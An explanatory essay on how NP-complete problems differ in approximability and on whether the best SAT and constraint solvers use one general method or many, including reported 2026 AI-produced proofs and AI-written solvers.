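The NP-complete problems are in one sense a single problem, because a polynomial-time method for solving any one of them exactly would give such a method for all the others. But they differ greatly in how hard they are to approximate. Some have fast methods that get as close as desired to the best answer, while for others finding even a very poor approximation is NP-hard. Complexity theory therefore gives some support to both views of general intelligence.

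### Exact answers

In 1971 Stephen Cook proved that every problem in NP reduces to SAT, the problem of deciding whether some choice of true and false values for the variables makes a logical formula true. Levin proved a similar result independently and published it in the same 1973 paper as his universal search.

Every problem in NP has a program that quickly checks proposed proofs. The reduction describes a run of this program as a table, with a row for each step and a column for each memory cell. Each variable in the formula stands for a statement such as "cell 7 contains a 1 at step 12". The formula requires the first row to contain the instance, each later row to follow from the one above, and the last row to contain the answer "yes". It leaves the cells for the proof open, so some choice of values makes the formula true exactly when the program would accept some proof. A run of 1,000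 steps can use only about 1,000 cells, so the table has about a million entries. The formula stays a manageable size because each entry depends on only a few entries in the row above.

In 1972 Richard Karp showed that SAT reduces to many familiar problems. His list of 21 NP-complete problems included packing a knapsack, colouring a graph and finding a round trip. A graph is a set of points (vertices), some of which are joined by lines (edges). The three-colouring problem is to decide whether three colours are enough to colour the vertices so that no edge joins two of the same colour.

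The smallest interesting graph is a triangle. To translate its three-colouring problem into SAT, take one variable for each pairing of a vertex with a colour, such as "vertex 1 is red". Three vertices and three colours make 9 variables. The formula then needs three groups of clauses, all of which must be true:

- Each vertex has at least one colour. For vertex 1, the clause is "vertex 1 is red, or green, or blue". This takes 3 clauses.
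- No vertex has two colours. Each vertex needs a clause for each pair of colours, such as "vertex 1 is not red, or vertex 1 is not green". This takes 9 clauses.
- The ends of an edge have different colours. Each edge needs a clause for each colour, such as "vertex 1 is not red, or vertex 2 is not red". This takes another 9 clauses.

The formula has 21 clauses, and six choices of values make it true, one for each way of giving the three vertices different colours. In general, a graph with n vertices and m edges needs 3n variables and 4n + 3m clauses. A graph with 1,000 vertices and 5,000 edges becomes a formula with 3,000 variables and 19,000 clauses, which a computer can write out almost instantly.

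SAT can also be translated into a graph problem, that of finding an independent set, which is a set of vertices with no edges between them. Each entry in each clause of the formula becomes a vertex. Edges join the entries within a clause to each other, and also join any two entries that contradict each other, such as "A" and "not A". An independent set therefore contains at most one entry from each clause, and no two entries that contradict each other. If it contains one from every clause, making those entries true makes the whole formula true. The colouring formula for the triangle has 21 clauses and becomes a graph with 45 vertices, so the question becomes whether that graph has an independent set of 21 vertices.

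This unity is useful in practice because one SAT-solving program can work on many kinds of problem. But translation can make an instance larger, as it did when 3 vertices became 45. A polynomial-time method still takes polynomial time when the size grows by a fixed power, because a fixed power of a fixed power is still a fixed power. Smaller savings may disappear. If a method takes 2^√n steps on instances of size n, and translation turns an instance of size n into one of size n², the method takes 2ⁿ steps on the translated instance.

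The Standard's *Shock, vindication, regret* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic each claimed in late 2026 that their AI models had disproved the exponential time hypothesis. The hypothesis implies that any method for 3-SAT, the version of SAT with at most three entries per clause, takes exponentially many steps in the worst case. UA.News' *OpenAI presents three claimed scientific results* reports that OpenAI's paper describes a subexponential algorithm, and that a group including two of the hypothesis's originators is to check the proof. Even if the claim is correct, it would not by itself make P equal NP, because a subexponential algorithm can still be far slower than a polynomial-time one.

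P versus NP remained open in late November 2026. NDTV's *Claude Claims Breakthrough In 47-Year-Old Math Problem* reported a claimed proof of a related statement about algebraic formulas, and noted that the paper does not resolve P versus NP. A few days later, *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets* (Basu and Sabin, 2026) reported rumours of unpublished breakthroughs.

### Approximate answers

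A vertex cover is a set of vertices that includes at least one end of every edge. If the edges are corridors and the vertices are junctions, guards at the junctions in the cover can together watch every corridor. No edge joins two vertices outside the cover, because such an edge would have neither end in the cover, so the vertices outside form an independent set. Finding the smallest vertex cover is therefore the same as finding the largest independent set, as long as the answer has to be exact.

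A simple method finds a cover at most twice as large as the smallest one. It picks an edge that the cover does not yet touch, adds both of its ends, and repeats until no such edge is left. The edges it picks share no ends, so every cover must contain at least one different vertex for each of these edges, and the method adds two per edge.

Suppose a graph has 1,000 vertices and its smallest cover has 500. Its largest independent set then also has 500. A cover within a factor of two of the smallest may contain all 1,000 vertices, which leaves an empty independent set. This happens if the graph consists of 500 separate connected pairs, because the method adds both vertices of every pair to the cover. The factor-of-two guarantee, which is useful for placing guards, therefore ensures nothing about the size of the independent set.

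Even a vertex cover close to the smallest possible can leave an independent set much smaller than the largest. Suppose a graph has 1,000 vertices and its smallest cover has 990, so its largest independent set has 10. A cover of 999 vertices is less than 1 per cent too large, but it leaves an independent set of one vertex, which is 90 per cent too small.

The known limits for the two problems also differ greatly. No known polynomial-time method guarantees a fixed factor below 2 for vertex cover on all graphs, and guaranteeing a factor below √2, or about 1.41, is NP-hard. For independent sets, Johan Håstad and later David Zuckerman showed that it is NP-hard to come within a factor of n^(1 − ε) of the largest set, for any positive ε. For a graph with a million vertices and ε = 0.01, this factor is about 870,000. A method with that guarantee could return a single vertex when the largest independent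 set had 870,000. Unless P equals NP, no polynomial-time method can meet even this weak guarantee on all large graphs.

Small changes to the travelling salesman problem can matter just as much. The earlier reduction gave two towns a distance of 1 if a road joined them and 2 otherwise. Suppose the second distance is 1,000n instead. If a round trip along the roads exists, the shortest tour has length n, and a method that comes within a factor of 1,000 must return a tour no longer than 1,000n. Any tour that leaves the roads is longer than that, so the method could be used to tell whether a round trip exists, which is an NP-complete question. The same argument works for any fixed factor. But Sanjeev Arora and Joseph Mitchell showed in the 1990s that if the towns are points on a flat map with straight-line distances, polynomial-time methods can come within any chosen percentage of the shortest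 tour.

| Problem | Best guarantee in polynomial time | What is NP-hard |
|---|---|---|
| Knapsack (packing the most valuable items under a weight limit) | Within any chosen percentage of the best | The exact answer |
| Travelling salesman, on a flat map | Within any chosen percentage of the best | The exact answer |
| Vertex cover | About twice the smallest | Any factor below about 1.41 |
| Travelling salesman, with arbitrary distances | No fixed factor known | Any fixed factor |
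| Independent set | A factor only slightly smaller than n | A factor of n^(1 − ε), for any ε above 0 |

All five problems are NP-hard, so they are equally hard if the goal is an exact answer in polynomial time. But a reduction only has to preserve the right answer, so it can turn a nearly right answer to one problem into a useless answer to another.

### Can algorithms move between problems?

A commenter on LessWrong applied this to AI. They pointed out that researchers have repeatedly found fast algorithms that solve an NP-complete problem with very high probability or come very close to the best answer. But they said these algorithms stop being fast when used on another NP-complete problem, so researchers have to deal with each problem separately. The commenter thought narrow AI was in a similar position, while humans seemed to have something that worked across tasks.

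Another commenter objected that a single algorithm has the best known approximation guarantee for all problems made of local constraints. The first commenter asked whether this algorithm was just a combination of existing ones. The second replied that it was a single scheme based on semidefinite programming, and the best possible one if the unique games conjecture is true. The second commenter agreed that one could call constraint satisfaction "just another narrow task", but thought one could keep classifying tasks this way all the way up to human intelligence.

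Others asked why people couldn't simply translate every problem into SAT. A commenter who had written travelling salesman programs replied that general search strategies still work after translation, but finely tuned ones often don't. One of the commenter's programs found clusters of cities and moved each cluster as a unit, which greatly improved its results when the cities were clustered. The commenter doubted that this would work in other formulations of the problem.

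Participants in the thread also distinguished two meanings of "with high probability". In the first, an algorithm that makes random choices has, say, a 90 per cent chance of solving any given instance, including the hardest. Such an algorithm would carry over to every other problem in NP. In the second, an algorithm solves 90 per cent of instances and always fails on the rest, and it may be no use for other problems.

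One commenter made up a problem to show the difference. The input is a string of n bits. If it starts with exactly √n zeros (rounded down) followed by a 1, the task is to decide whether the rest, read as a 3-SAT formula, can be satisfied. Otherwise, the task is to say whether the string has an odd number of 1s. The problem is NP-complete because it contains 3-SAT. But a random string of 10,000 bits has only a 1 in 2¹⁰¹ chance of starting with 100 zeros and a 1, so a program that only counts 1s is right on nearly every instance, even though it is no help with 3-SAT.

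Approximations and methods for typical instances do not automatically carry over from one NP-hard problem to another, as the first commenter said. But the second commenter was right that researchers don't always have to start again for each problem, and a theorem from 2008 shows how widely a single method can apply.

### One method for all local constraints

The theorem concerns constraint satisfaction problems. Håstad defines these as having a set of variables and a set of constraints, where each constraint involves a constant number of variables. The goal is to satisfy every constraint or, failing that, as many as possible. In three-colouring, the variables are the vertices' colours, and each edge is a constraint on two of them. In 3-SAT, each clause is a constraint on up to three variables.

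Max-Cut is one of the simplest examples. Suppose a host wants to divide guests between two rooms to separate as many pairs of enemies as possible. The guests are vertices and the pairs of enemies are edges. Tossing a coin for each guest separates half of the pairs on average. In 1995 Michel Goemans and David Williamson published a much better method, which guarantees separating at least 87.8% of the maximum possible number of pairs on average.

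Give each guest i a number xᵢ, which is 1 for the first room and −1 for the second. For a pair of enemies i and j, the quantity (1 − xᵢxⱼ)/2 is 1 if they are in different rooms and 0 if they are in the same one. Finding the numbers that give the largest total is NP-hard. Goemans and Williamson therefore replaced each number with an arrow vᵢ of length 1, which can point in any direction in a space of up to n dimensions. They then maximised

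Σ (1 − vᵢ · vⱼ)/2,

where the sum runs over all pairs of enemies and vᵢ · vⱼ is the cosine of the angle between the two arrows. Semidefinite programming, a technique for optimising over such arrows, can do this in polynomial time to any desired accuracy. The total is at least as large as the best division of the guests, because putting everyone on a single line, pointing one way or the other, is one of the permitted arrangements.

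To assign guests to rooms, the method cuts the space in half through the centre, in a random direction. Guests whose arrows point to one side of the cut go in the first room, and the rest go in the second. Two arrows at an angle θ end up on different sides with probability θ/180°.

If three guests are all enemies of each other, the best division separates two of the three pairs. The arrows spread out at 120°, so each pair contributes (1 − cos 120°)/2 = 0.75, for a total of 2.25. A random slice separates each pair with probability 120/180, which gives two pairs on average, the best possible. Other graphs are less favourable. The ratio of a pair's probability of separation to its contribution is lowest at about 134°, where the probability is 0.742 and the contribution is 0.845. This minimum ratio is 0.878, which proves the guarantee.

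The textbook *Mathematics of Data Science* (2026) gives two limits on improving this figure. Guaranteeing a ratio better than 16/17, or about 0.941, is NP-hard. If the unique games conjecture is true, guaranteeing anything better than 0.878 is also NP-hard.

*Optimal Algorithms and Inapproximability Results for Every CSP?* (Raghavendra, 2008) extended this to all constraint satisfaction problems, using one simple semidefinite program that works for any of them. Besides the arrows, the program gives each constraint a set of probabilities for the possible values of its variables, and it requires these probabilities to fit the angles between the arrows. Raghavendra proved that, if the conjecture is true, this program gives the best possible approximation ratio for every such problem.

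The proof uses the program's failures as evidence that every other method must fail too. In the example of the three guests, the program's total is 2.25, but the best real solution reaches only 2. Raghavendra showed how to use any instance with such a gap to build a reduction. If another method had a better guarantee than the gap allows, the reduction would turn it into a fast method for unique games.

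*How to round any CSP* (Raghavendra and Steurer, 2009) gives an efficient way to turn the arrows into a solution for any of these problems. The scheme groups variables with similar arrows and treats each group as one variable. The resulting instance is so small that trying every solution takes constant time, although the constant grows very quickly with the desired accuracy. The scheme is general, but part of it is a search for an answer suited to the particular instance.

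This is complexity theory's best support for the unified view. One polynomial-time method covers a very wide range of problems and, if the conjecture holds, no specialised method for any one of them can offer a better guarantee.

However, the guarantee can be weak. Consider equations such as A + B + C = 1, where each variable is 0 or 1 and only the remainder after division by 2 counts. Random values satisfy half of these equations on average. Håstad proved that even if some choice of values satisfies 99 per cent of them, finding one that satisfies 51 per cent is NP-hard, so unless P = NP, no efficient algorithm can guarantee much more than random values achieve on average.

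The ratio also depends on whether one counts the constraints satisfied or the constraints violated. If the best solution satisfies 99 per cent of the constraints and a method satisfies 98 per cent, the method satisfies about 0.99 times as many as the best solution but violates twice as many. An engineer who has to repair every violation would use the second ratio. Raghavendra's result concerns the number of constraints satisfied.

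### The unique games conjecture

Subhash Khot proposed the unique games conjecture in 2002. In a unique game, the task is to colour the vertices of a graph with k colours so that as many of the edges' rules as possible are satisfied. Each rule matches every colour at one end of an edge with exactly one colour at the other. Max-Cut is the case with two colours in which every rule requires the two ends of an edge to have different colours.

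It's easy to tell whether any colouring satisfies all the rules. Once we choose a colour for one vertex, the rules determine the colours of its neighbours, then of their neighbours, and so on. If this leads to a contradiction, we try another colour for the first vertex. With k colours, a connected graph needs at most k attempts.

But a single broken rule can make this method go wrong from that point on. The conjecture is that, for any small positive numbers ε and δ, there is a number of colours for which it is NP-hard to distinguish games where some colouring satisfies at least a fraction 1 − ε of the rules from games where no colouring satisfies more than a fraction δ. If ε and δ are both 0.01, the task is to distinguish games that are at least 99 per cent satisfiable from games that are at most 1 per cent satisfiable.

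Experts disagreed for years about whether the unique games conjecture was true. *Mathematics of Data Science* mentions a subexponential algorithm for unique games, which led some to think the problem might be easier than other NP-hard ones. In Quanta Magazine's *First Big Steps Toward Proving the Unique Games Conjecture* (2018), Dor Minzer recalled that some people had expected the conjecture to be refuted sooner or later. By then, Minzer, Khot and Muli Safra had completed a proof of a weaker version, in which the rules match colours two to two. Boaz Barak of Harvard called the new work very strong evidence for the full conjecture.

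On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published a proof written by one of its AI models. According to *What the Machine Invented* (2026), a survey of the mathematics OpenAI released, the proof gives a polynomial-time reduction from 3-SAT to unique games for every ε and δ between 0 and 1/2. The release includes 475 files in Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check. These files contain the full statement and prove several earlier theorems the argument depends on.

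The computer-checked version makes a mistake in the reasoning unlikely, although people still need to confirm that the formal statement means what the paper claims. In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) wrote the day after the release that he was "pretty sure" it was a proof, but that no human seemed to have understood it yet. He quoted his wife, Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked towards a proof for years and found the paper almost unreadable without AI help. She also said that the release proved the best possible NP-hardness results for Max-Cut and all constraint satisfaction problems without using the conjecture.

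If either set of proofs is correct, Raghavendra's theorem no longer needs the conjecture as an assumption. No polynomial-time method could then beat 0.878 for Max-Cut unless P equals NP. A proof would also settle vertex cover, because Khot and Oded Regev showed that the conjecture implies that approximating it within any fixed factor below 2 is NP-hard. The simple method of adding both ends of an edge would then have essentially the best possible guarantee.

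### Which constraint problems are easy to solve exactly?

Many constraint satisfaction problems are not NP-hard at all. Two-colouring a graph is easy, for example, because the colour of one vertex determines the colours of its neighbours. In 1978 Thomas Schaefer worked out exactly which kinds of constraint make a problem easy when every variable is either true or false. He found six easy cases:

- Setting every variable to false satisfies every constraint.
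- Setting every variable to true satisfies every constraint.
- Every constraint is equivalent to rules such as "if A and B, then C", or rules that forbid certain variables from all being true together.
- Every constraint has the form of the previous case after true and false change places.
- Every constraint is equivalent to clauses with at most two entries.
- Every constraint is equivalent to equations in which only odd and even matter.

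Schaefer proved that every other set of constraint types gives an NP-complete problem, so each of his problems is either in P or NP-complete. This was surprising because Richard Ladner had shown in 1975 that, if P and NP differ, some problems in NP are neither.

Tomás Feder and Moshe Vardi conjectured in the 1990s that the same split holds for variables with any finite number of values. Researchers proved it case by case for years. *Constraint Satisfaction Problem Dichotomy for Finite Templates* (2017) describes how Andrei Bulatov proved it for variables with three values and others for up to seven. In 2017, Bulatov and Dmitriy Zhuk independently proved the whole conjecture, Bulatov in *A dichotomy theorem for nonuniform CSPs* and Zhuk in *A Proof of the CSP Dichotomy Conjecture*.

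The dividing line depends on whether there is a suitable way to combine solutions into new solutions. For example, if a problem's clauses have at most two entries, you can combine any three solutions by giving each variable the value it has in most of them, and the result is always a solution. If this majority vote makes the first entry of a clause false, that entry was false in at least two of the three solutions. The second entry must have been true in those two solutions, so the vote makes it true.

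Majority voting fails for clauses with three entries. For the clause "A or B or C", one solution might make only A true, a second only B and a third only C. Each variable is then false in two of the three solutions, so the vote makes all of them false, which violates the clause.

Majority voting also fails for equations about odd and even, but adding three solutions together works. In general, a problem is easy if it has an operation that always combines solutions into a solution and, when all its inputs but one are equal, gives the same result whatever the position of the different one. If no such operation exists, as with three-colouring, the problem is NP-complete.

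Two methods, local consistency and elimination, solve most of the easy problems. Local consistency looks at a few variables at a time and rules out values that cannot fit together, much as people solve sudoku. This is enough for clauses with two entries and for if-then rules, but not for equations. Imagine 1,000 odd-or-even equations in which every variable appears exactly twice and the right-hand sides add up to an odd number. Adding all the equations cancels every variable and leaves 0 = 1, so they have no solution. But any 999 of them do have a solution, provided the equations do not split into groups with no variables in common. Checking only small groups of equations can therefore miss the contradiction, whereas elimination, the school method of adding and subtracting equations, finds it quickly.

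Zhuk's algorithm combines local consistency with elimination. It first uses local consistency to remove impossible values. It then looks for certain special subsets of the remaining values, and narrows a variable to such a subset when it finds one. The hard part of the proof is showing that this narrowing never removes the last solution. *A simplified proof of the CSP Dichotomy Conjecture and XY-symmetric operations* (Zhuk, 2024) later simplified this part. When no such subset is left, the remaining difficulty is a system of linear equations, which the algorithm solves by elimination. It checks the results against the original constraints and adds more equations if needed. Bulatov's algorithm also builds on local consistency and a generalised form of elimination.

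A single algorithm therefore solves every easy problem of this kind. Supporters of the unified view can point out that it replaces a long list of separate methods. But the algorithm contains two methods that exploit different kinds of structure, and a procedure for deciding when each applies, so by the definitions of the two views it is a small set of specialised tools.

The odd-or-even equations also show why a general system would benefit from more than one method. If the equations have an exact solution, elimination finds it in polynomial time. Raghavendra's method is guaranteed to satisfy only about half of them, because the guarantee must also cover instances where 1 per cent of the equations are wrong. Elimination is useless on those instances, since one wrong equation can make everything derived from it wrong. A system that tried elimination first would do better on some instances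 and lose almost nothing on the others.

### Problems outside these theorems

Both theorems apply only to local constraints, each involving a fixed number of variables. The travelling salesman problem falls outside them because its route must form a single loop, a constraint that involves every city. Vertex cover has only local constraints, but neither theorem applies to it directly because the solution must also be as small as possible. The dichotomy theorem also requires each variable to have a finite number of possible values, which excludes many problems in which times or distances can take any value.

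Even for local constraints, the theorems classify problems by the types of constraint they allow and assume that these can be connected in any way, but real instances may be connected in ways that make them easier. Three-colouring is NP-complete, but it is trivial on a graph without cycles, where two colours are always enough. Similarly, the best general method for Max-Cut is no longer the best if we know that no guest has many enemies. Uriel Feige, Marek Karpinski and Michael Langberg showed in 2002 that the guarantee rises from 0.878 to at least 0.921 if no guest has more than three. Their method starts with the same semidefinite program, with extra constraints, and then moves guests who would be better off in the other room. Research on such graphs continues, and *Optimal Algorithms and Hardness for Max-Cut in Bounded Degree Graphs* (2026) already cites OpenAI's proof.

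## Do the best solvers for hard problems use one method or several?

Competitions between SAT solvers measure how well methods work on actual formulas, whereas the theorems about constraint problems concern what a method can guarantee. The best general-purpose solvers share one core method, clause learning, which works on a wide range of problems. They also include other methods for formulas on which clause learning fails. Programs that choose a solver for each formula can outperform any single solver, and solvers written for one family of formulas can outperform general-purpose solvers on that family.

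### How clause learning works

SAT solvers of the 1960s guessed the value of one variable at a time and reversed the latest guess when they reached a contradiction. Modern solvers also work out why the contradiction arose. *Satisfiability Solving with LLMs* (2026) summarises the steps, and a formula with five variables is enough to show them:

1. not C, or D
2. not A, or not D, or E
3. not A, or not D, or not E
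4. B, or C

- **Guess.** The solver guesses that A is true, then B, then C. The guesses for A and B do not force any other values.
- **Propagate.** Since C is true, clause 1 forces D to be true. Clause 2 then forces E to be true.
- **Learn.** Clause 3 is now false. Clauses 2 and 3 differ only over E, so one of them must fail whenever A and D are both true. The solver adds a new clause, "not A, or not D".
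- **Jump back.** The new clause does not mention B, so the solver returns to the point just after it guessed A and cancels the guesses for B and C. Since A is still true, the new clause makes D false, clause 1 makes C false, and clause 4 makes B true. All the clauses now hold, whatever the value of E.

The older method would have reversed only the guess for C. It could then have guessed that D was true and reached the same contradiction. In a large formula, it may reach the same contradiction thousands of times, each time with different values for unrelated variables.

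Armin Biere, who develops SAT solvers at the University of Freiburg, lists GRASP (1997) and Chaff (2001) as the seminal clause-learning solvers (Biere, 2023). Their successors can handle some formulas with millions of variables and clauses (Green, Le Goues and Brown, 2026, *The Case for Automated Hyperspecialization*).

Such large formulas usually come from structured problems. A formula that describes a circuit has a variable for every wire, but the circuit's inputs determine all the other wires, so a few guesses can force thousands of values. A contradiction often involves only a small part of the circuit, which keeps the learned clause short. Short clauses help more because a clause with two entries rules out a quarter of all assignments, while one with 20 rules out about one in a million. This only partly explains which large formulas are easy, and researchers have no complete theory.

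### Small formulas that defeat it

Some tiny formulas are far harder. The pigeonhole formula states that 11 pigeons each sit in one of 10 holes and that no two share a hole. It has 110 variables and 561 clauses, and a person can see by counting that it is impossible.

Clause learning cannot use counting arguments. It derives new clauses only by combining existing ones, as it did with clauses 2 and 3 above. This form of reasoning is called resolution. In 1985 Armin Haken proved that the length of even the shortest resolution proof of the pigeonhole formula grows exponentially with the number of holes, so better guesses cannot make clause learning fast on this formula.

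A different method, symmetry breaking, makes the pigeonhole formula easy. The pigeons are interchangeable, so a solver can add clauses that keep only one arrangement from each group of equivalent ones. Similarly, clause learning can need exponentially long proofs for the odd-or-even equations that elimination solves in polynomial time.

Random formulas are hard for another reason. Suppose each clause contains three variables chosen at random, and a coin toss decides whether to put "not" in front of each. Any given assignment satisfies such a clause with probability 7/8, so a formula with n variables and m clauses has

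2ⁿ × (7/8)ᵐ

satisfying assignments on average. For 100 variables and 300 clauses, this is about 5 trillion. For 600 clauses it is about 0.00002, so almost no formula of that size has a solution.

The average number of solutions drops below 1 at about 5.19 clauses per variable. But most large random formulas already have no solutions above about 4.27 clauses per variable. Between these two ratios, a few formulas with enormous numbers of solutions keep the average above 1. The figure of 4.27 comes from experiments and from calculations that use methods from statistical physics.

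Formulas near this threshold tend to be the hardest for their size. Well below it, formulas have so many solutions that a solver soon finds one. Well above it, contradictions appear after a few guesses, and each rules out a large part of the search. Near the threshold, formulas have few solutions or none, and a solver has to make many guesses before it reaches a contradiction. Above the threshold, the work still grows exponentially with the number of variables, but more slowly.

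Local search often works better on random formulas that have solutions. It starts with a value for every variable and keeps changing values to reduce the number of false clauses, but it cannot prove that a formula has no solution. In a 2012 competition, a local-search solver called CCASat solved 423 of 600 random formulas, more than any other entrant. On 600 difficult combinatorial puzzles, it solved 184 and came second to last, according to SAT Challenge's *Results* (2012).

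### Choosing a solver for each formula

If solvers have such different strengths, a program that picks the right one each time should beat them all. In 1976 the computer scientist John Rice described this as the algorithm selection problem. Let P(x) be the probability of meeting instance x, f(x) a list of measurable features of x, and t(a, x) the time that algorithm a takes on x. The task is to find a rule S that uses the features to choose an algorithm and minimises

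Σ P(x) × t(S(f(x)), x),

where the sum runs over all instances. Rice's version allows other measures of performance, but running time is the natural one for SAT.

Suppose one solver takes 1 second on formula X and 1,000 seconds on formula Y, while another takes 1,000 seconds on X and 1 second on Y. Each averages about 500 seconds, but a perfect selector, which always picks the faster solver, averages 1 second. A real selector can achieve this only if X and Y differ in features that are quick to measure.

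SATzilla, the best-known selector for SAT, is the work of Xu, Hutter and colleagues (2011), in *SATzilla*. (This is Frank Hutter, not the Marcus Hutter who devised AIXI.) It works as follows:

1. Its developers run several existing solvers on a large collection of formulas and record the running times.
2. They compute features of each formula, such as the number of clauses per variable, how the variables are connected, and how well short trial runs go.
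3. For each solver, they fit a statistical model that predicts running time from these features.
4. Given a new formula, SATzilla predicts how long the features will take to compute, because on a huge formula this alone can take too long, as *Simple Algorithm Portfolio for SAT* (2011) explains.
5. If the features are affordable, SATzilla computes them, predicts each solver's running time and runs the solver with the lowest prediction.

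SATzilla, which picks a solver for each formula, won three gold medals in the 2007 SAT Competition. It originally based its choice on predictions of how long each solver would take. The 2012 version instead used models to compare the solvers two at a time and picked the one that won the most comparisons. Each track of the 2012 SAT Challenge had 600 formulas, and programs were scored on how many they solved within 900 seconds each.

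| Type of formula | Best single solver entered | SATzilla version for this type | Perfect selector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Industrial applications | 475 | 531 | 568 |
| Hard combinatorial puzzles | 367 | 476 | 529 |
| Random, with solutions | 423 | 321 | 558 |

On industrial formulas, SATzilla closed about 60 per cent of the gap between the best single solver entered and a perfect selector. On combinatorial formulas, it closed about two thirds. On random formulas, it did worse than CCASat alone, because CCASat was a new entrant and not among the solvers SATzilla could choose from. SATzilla still beat the previous year's gold medallist, which solved 303 of them.

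The organisers also tested a version of SATzilla that covered all three types. It solved 515, 473 and 306 formulas, only slightly fewer than the three separate versions. This small difference is what we would expect if the toolbox view is right.

ppfolio, which runs a few solvers side by side without examining the formula, solved 422 of the combinatorial formulas. This was well above the best single solver's 367, so some of the benefit comes simply from having several methods. But it solved only 423 industrial formulas, fewer than the best single solver, because every solver that makes no progress uses up time.

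Competitions for related problems show similar gaps. Pseudo-Boolean problems, for example, use weighted sums of true/false variables. The French laboratory CRIL reported that in one category of a 2025 contest for these problems, the best solver solved 172 of 208 instances, while choosing the best solver for each instance would have solved 201.

### What recent winners have in common

Later SAT Competitions restricted portfolios in the main track, so their results are better evidence about the best single solver than about the value of choosing among several. Clause learning has dominated under these rules. The University of Freiburg's *SAT Competition 2024 Medals* (2024) reports that Biere's group won all three categories of the 2024 main track with Kissat, a clause-learning solver, and that the runners-up descended from earlier versions of Kissat.

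AE-Kissat-MAB, a modified version of Kissat, won the main track in 2025 by solving 327 of 400 formulas (Codel, Fazekas and colleagues, 2025, *The Results of SAT Competition 2025*). It was best on formulas with solutions, but CaDiCaL, another of the Freiburg group's solvers, was best on those without. "MAB" stands for multi-armed bandit, a technique that tries several options and increasingly favours those that have worked well. Solvers of this kind use it to switch between rules for picking the next variable.

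Symmetry breaking was important in 2026. The main-track winner combined Kissat with a symmetry-breaking program called Satsuma and solved 276 formulas, according to SAtRes' *Our FLoC 2026* (2026), a post by a research group in Karlsruhe. The group's own program, Mallob, won the track for 32-core computers, solving 300 formulas to the runner-up's 282.

In *MallobSat scores 1st in SAT Competition* (2025), the SAtRes group joked about its winning solver's design, saying "naps" stood for "not a portfolio solver". The 2026 version still runs many nearly identical copies of Kissat, which share the clauses they learn, along with a few local-search programs. But *Mallob with Cascading Preprocessing in the SAT Competition 2026* (Schreiber, Rigi-Luperti and colleagues, 2026) describes a series of other methods that simplify the formula first, including symmetry breaking and elimination. If one of these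 solves the formula outright, the main search stops.

Clause learning does most of the searching in all these winners, which gives the unified view some support. But their other methods are also important, because symmetry breaking and elimination can solve formulas that clause learning cannot solve in any reasonable time.

### A specialised solver for the travelling salesman problem

Concorde, a program by David Applegate, Robert Bixby, Vašek Chvátal and William Cook, solves only travelling salesman problems. In 2006 it proved that a tour of 85,900 points on a computer chip was the shortest possible, using about 136 years of processor time spread over many machines. Keld Helsgaun had already found the tour with a heuristic program, but a heuristic cannot show that no shorter tour exists.

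To prove this, Concorde gives each pair of cities a number between 0 and 1, where 1 means the tour travels directly between them. The numbers at each city must add up to 2, since a tour arrives once and leaves once. Concorde then uses linear programming to find the numbers that minimise the total distance. Every real tour satisfies these conditions, so the minimum cannot exceed the length of the shortest tour.

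At first this minimum is usually too low. If six cities form two distant groups of three, the shortest solution is two separate triangles, not a single tour. Concorde then adds a constraint that the numbers on links between the groups must add up to at least 2, and solves the problem again. It has many kinds of constraint like this, most of them more complicated and all specific to tours. When they are not enough, it splits the problem into two cases, with and without a particular link. The proof is complete when no remaining case could contain a tour shorter than the best one known.

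A SAT solver could not realistically solve the same problem using a simple translation. With one variable for each pairing of a city with a position in the tour, the formula would have 7.4 billion variables, and it would need more than 300 trillion clauses just to stop two cities from sharing a position. More compact translations exist, but the formula would still have to add up distances and state that the total is below some limit. Proving that no tour meets that limit would involve the kind of counting that clause learning does badly.

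Concorde also uses linear programming and splitting into cases, two general techniques that general-purpose optimisation programs use too. But most of its advantage comes from using constraints that a tour must satisfy and methods for finding the useful ones quickly.

### Solvers written by AI

Language models have recently begun to do some of this engineering. In AutoSAT, an early system by Yiwen Sun and colleagues, a language model rewrote only the heuristics inside a clause-learning solver. The resulting solver beat MiniSat, an older solver, on 12 of 19 sets of formulas, but beat Kissat on only four.

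*Autonomous Code Evolution Meets NP-Completeness* (Yu, Liang and colleagues, 2025) describes SATLUTION, an Nvidia system that extends this approach to whole solvers. It was inspired by AlphaEvolve, Google DeepMind's system for improving algorithms. SATLUTION started with five solvers from the 2024 competition. In each cycle, one Claude model planned changes and another edited the code. The system then compiled the new solver, ran it on 115 simple formulas, checked its answers and proofs on harder ones, and measured its speed on all 400 of that competition's formulas. Of the versions produced in 70 cycles, 11 crashed on some formulas, 4 gave invalid answers or proofs, and 9 were much slower.

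The researchers then tested the evolved solvers on the 2025 formulas, which they had not used during development. The best three solved 347, 345 and 344 of the 400, compared with 334 for AE-Kissat-MAB, the official winner. The researchers ran these tests on their own computers, where AE-Kissat-MAB solved seven more formulas than in the official competition.

The test shows that SATLUTION did not simply memorise answers to the 2024 formulas, and its rules banned optimisations for particular formulas. The test is weaker evidence about unfamiliar kinds of problem. According to Codel and colleagues, only 184 of the formulas used in 2025 were new submissions, while the others came from older submissions and an anniversary track. Many of them therefore probably resembled formulas that the original five solvers already handled well.

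SATLUTION also needed human help. Yu and colleagues report that it often struggled when fully automated, so people fixed errors and suggested broader strategies. Computing and model use cost less than $20,000, not counting these people's time.

Some of SATLUTION's improvements were new ways of choosing between methods. For example, solvers can spend time shortening the clauses they have learned. Doing this aggressively helps prove that a formula has no solution, but can slow the search for a solution when there is one. SATLUTION added a bandit algorithm that adjusts how much effort the solver puts into shortening clauses as it runs.

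Green and colleagues took the opposite approach and used AI to write a separate solver for each of 189 families of formulas. A family might come from one software-checking tool or one mathematical puzzle. They gave a coding agent running GPT-5.6 Sol 80 per cent of each family's formulas and kept the rest for testing. The agent wrote each solver from scratch, at an average cost of $37.

Each new specialised solver was tested against whichever of four recent competition winners had done best on the training formulas from the same family. A solver's score was its running time, or twice the time limit if it failed. Including the time to check the answers, the specialised solvers' scores were on average about five times better. They beat the chosen winner on 121 of the 189 families and were at least 100 times better on 14 per cent.

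Many of the gains came from recovering structure that the translation into SAT had hidden. In one family of problems, the task is to decide whether rooks can be placed on a chessboard under certain constraints. The specialised solver for this family detects the chessboard in the formula and shows that the constraints require more rooks than the rows can hold. Clause learning fails on the pigeonhole formula because that formula requires the same kind of counting argument.

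Specialisation also made some solvers fragile. On one graph-colouring family, the specialised solver's score was about 10,000 times worse than the competition winner's because of a single test formula. That formula's variables had been renamed and its clauses reordered, and the training set contained nothing like it. Without that formula, the specialised solver did better than the winner.

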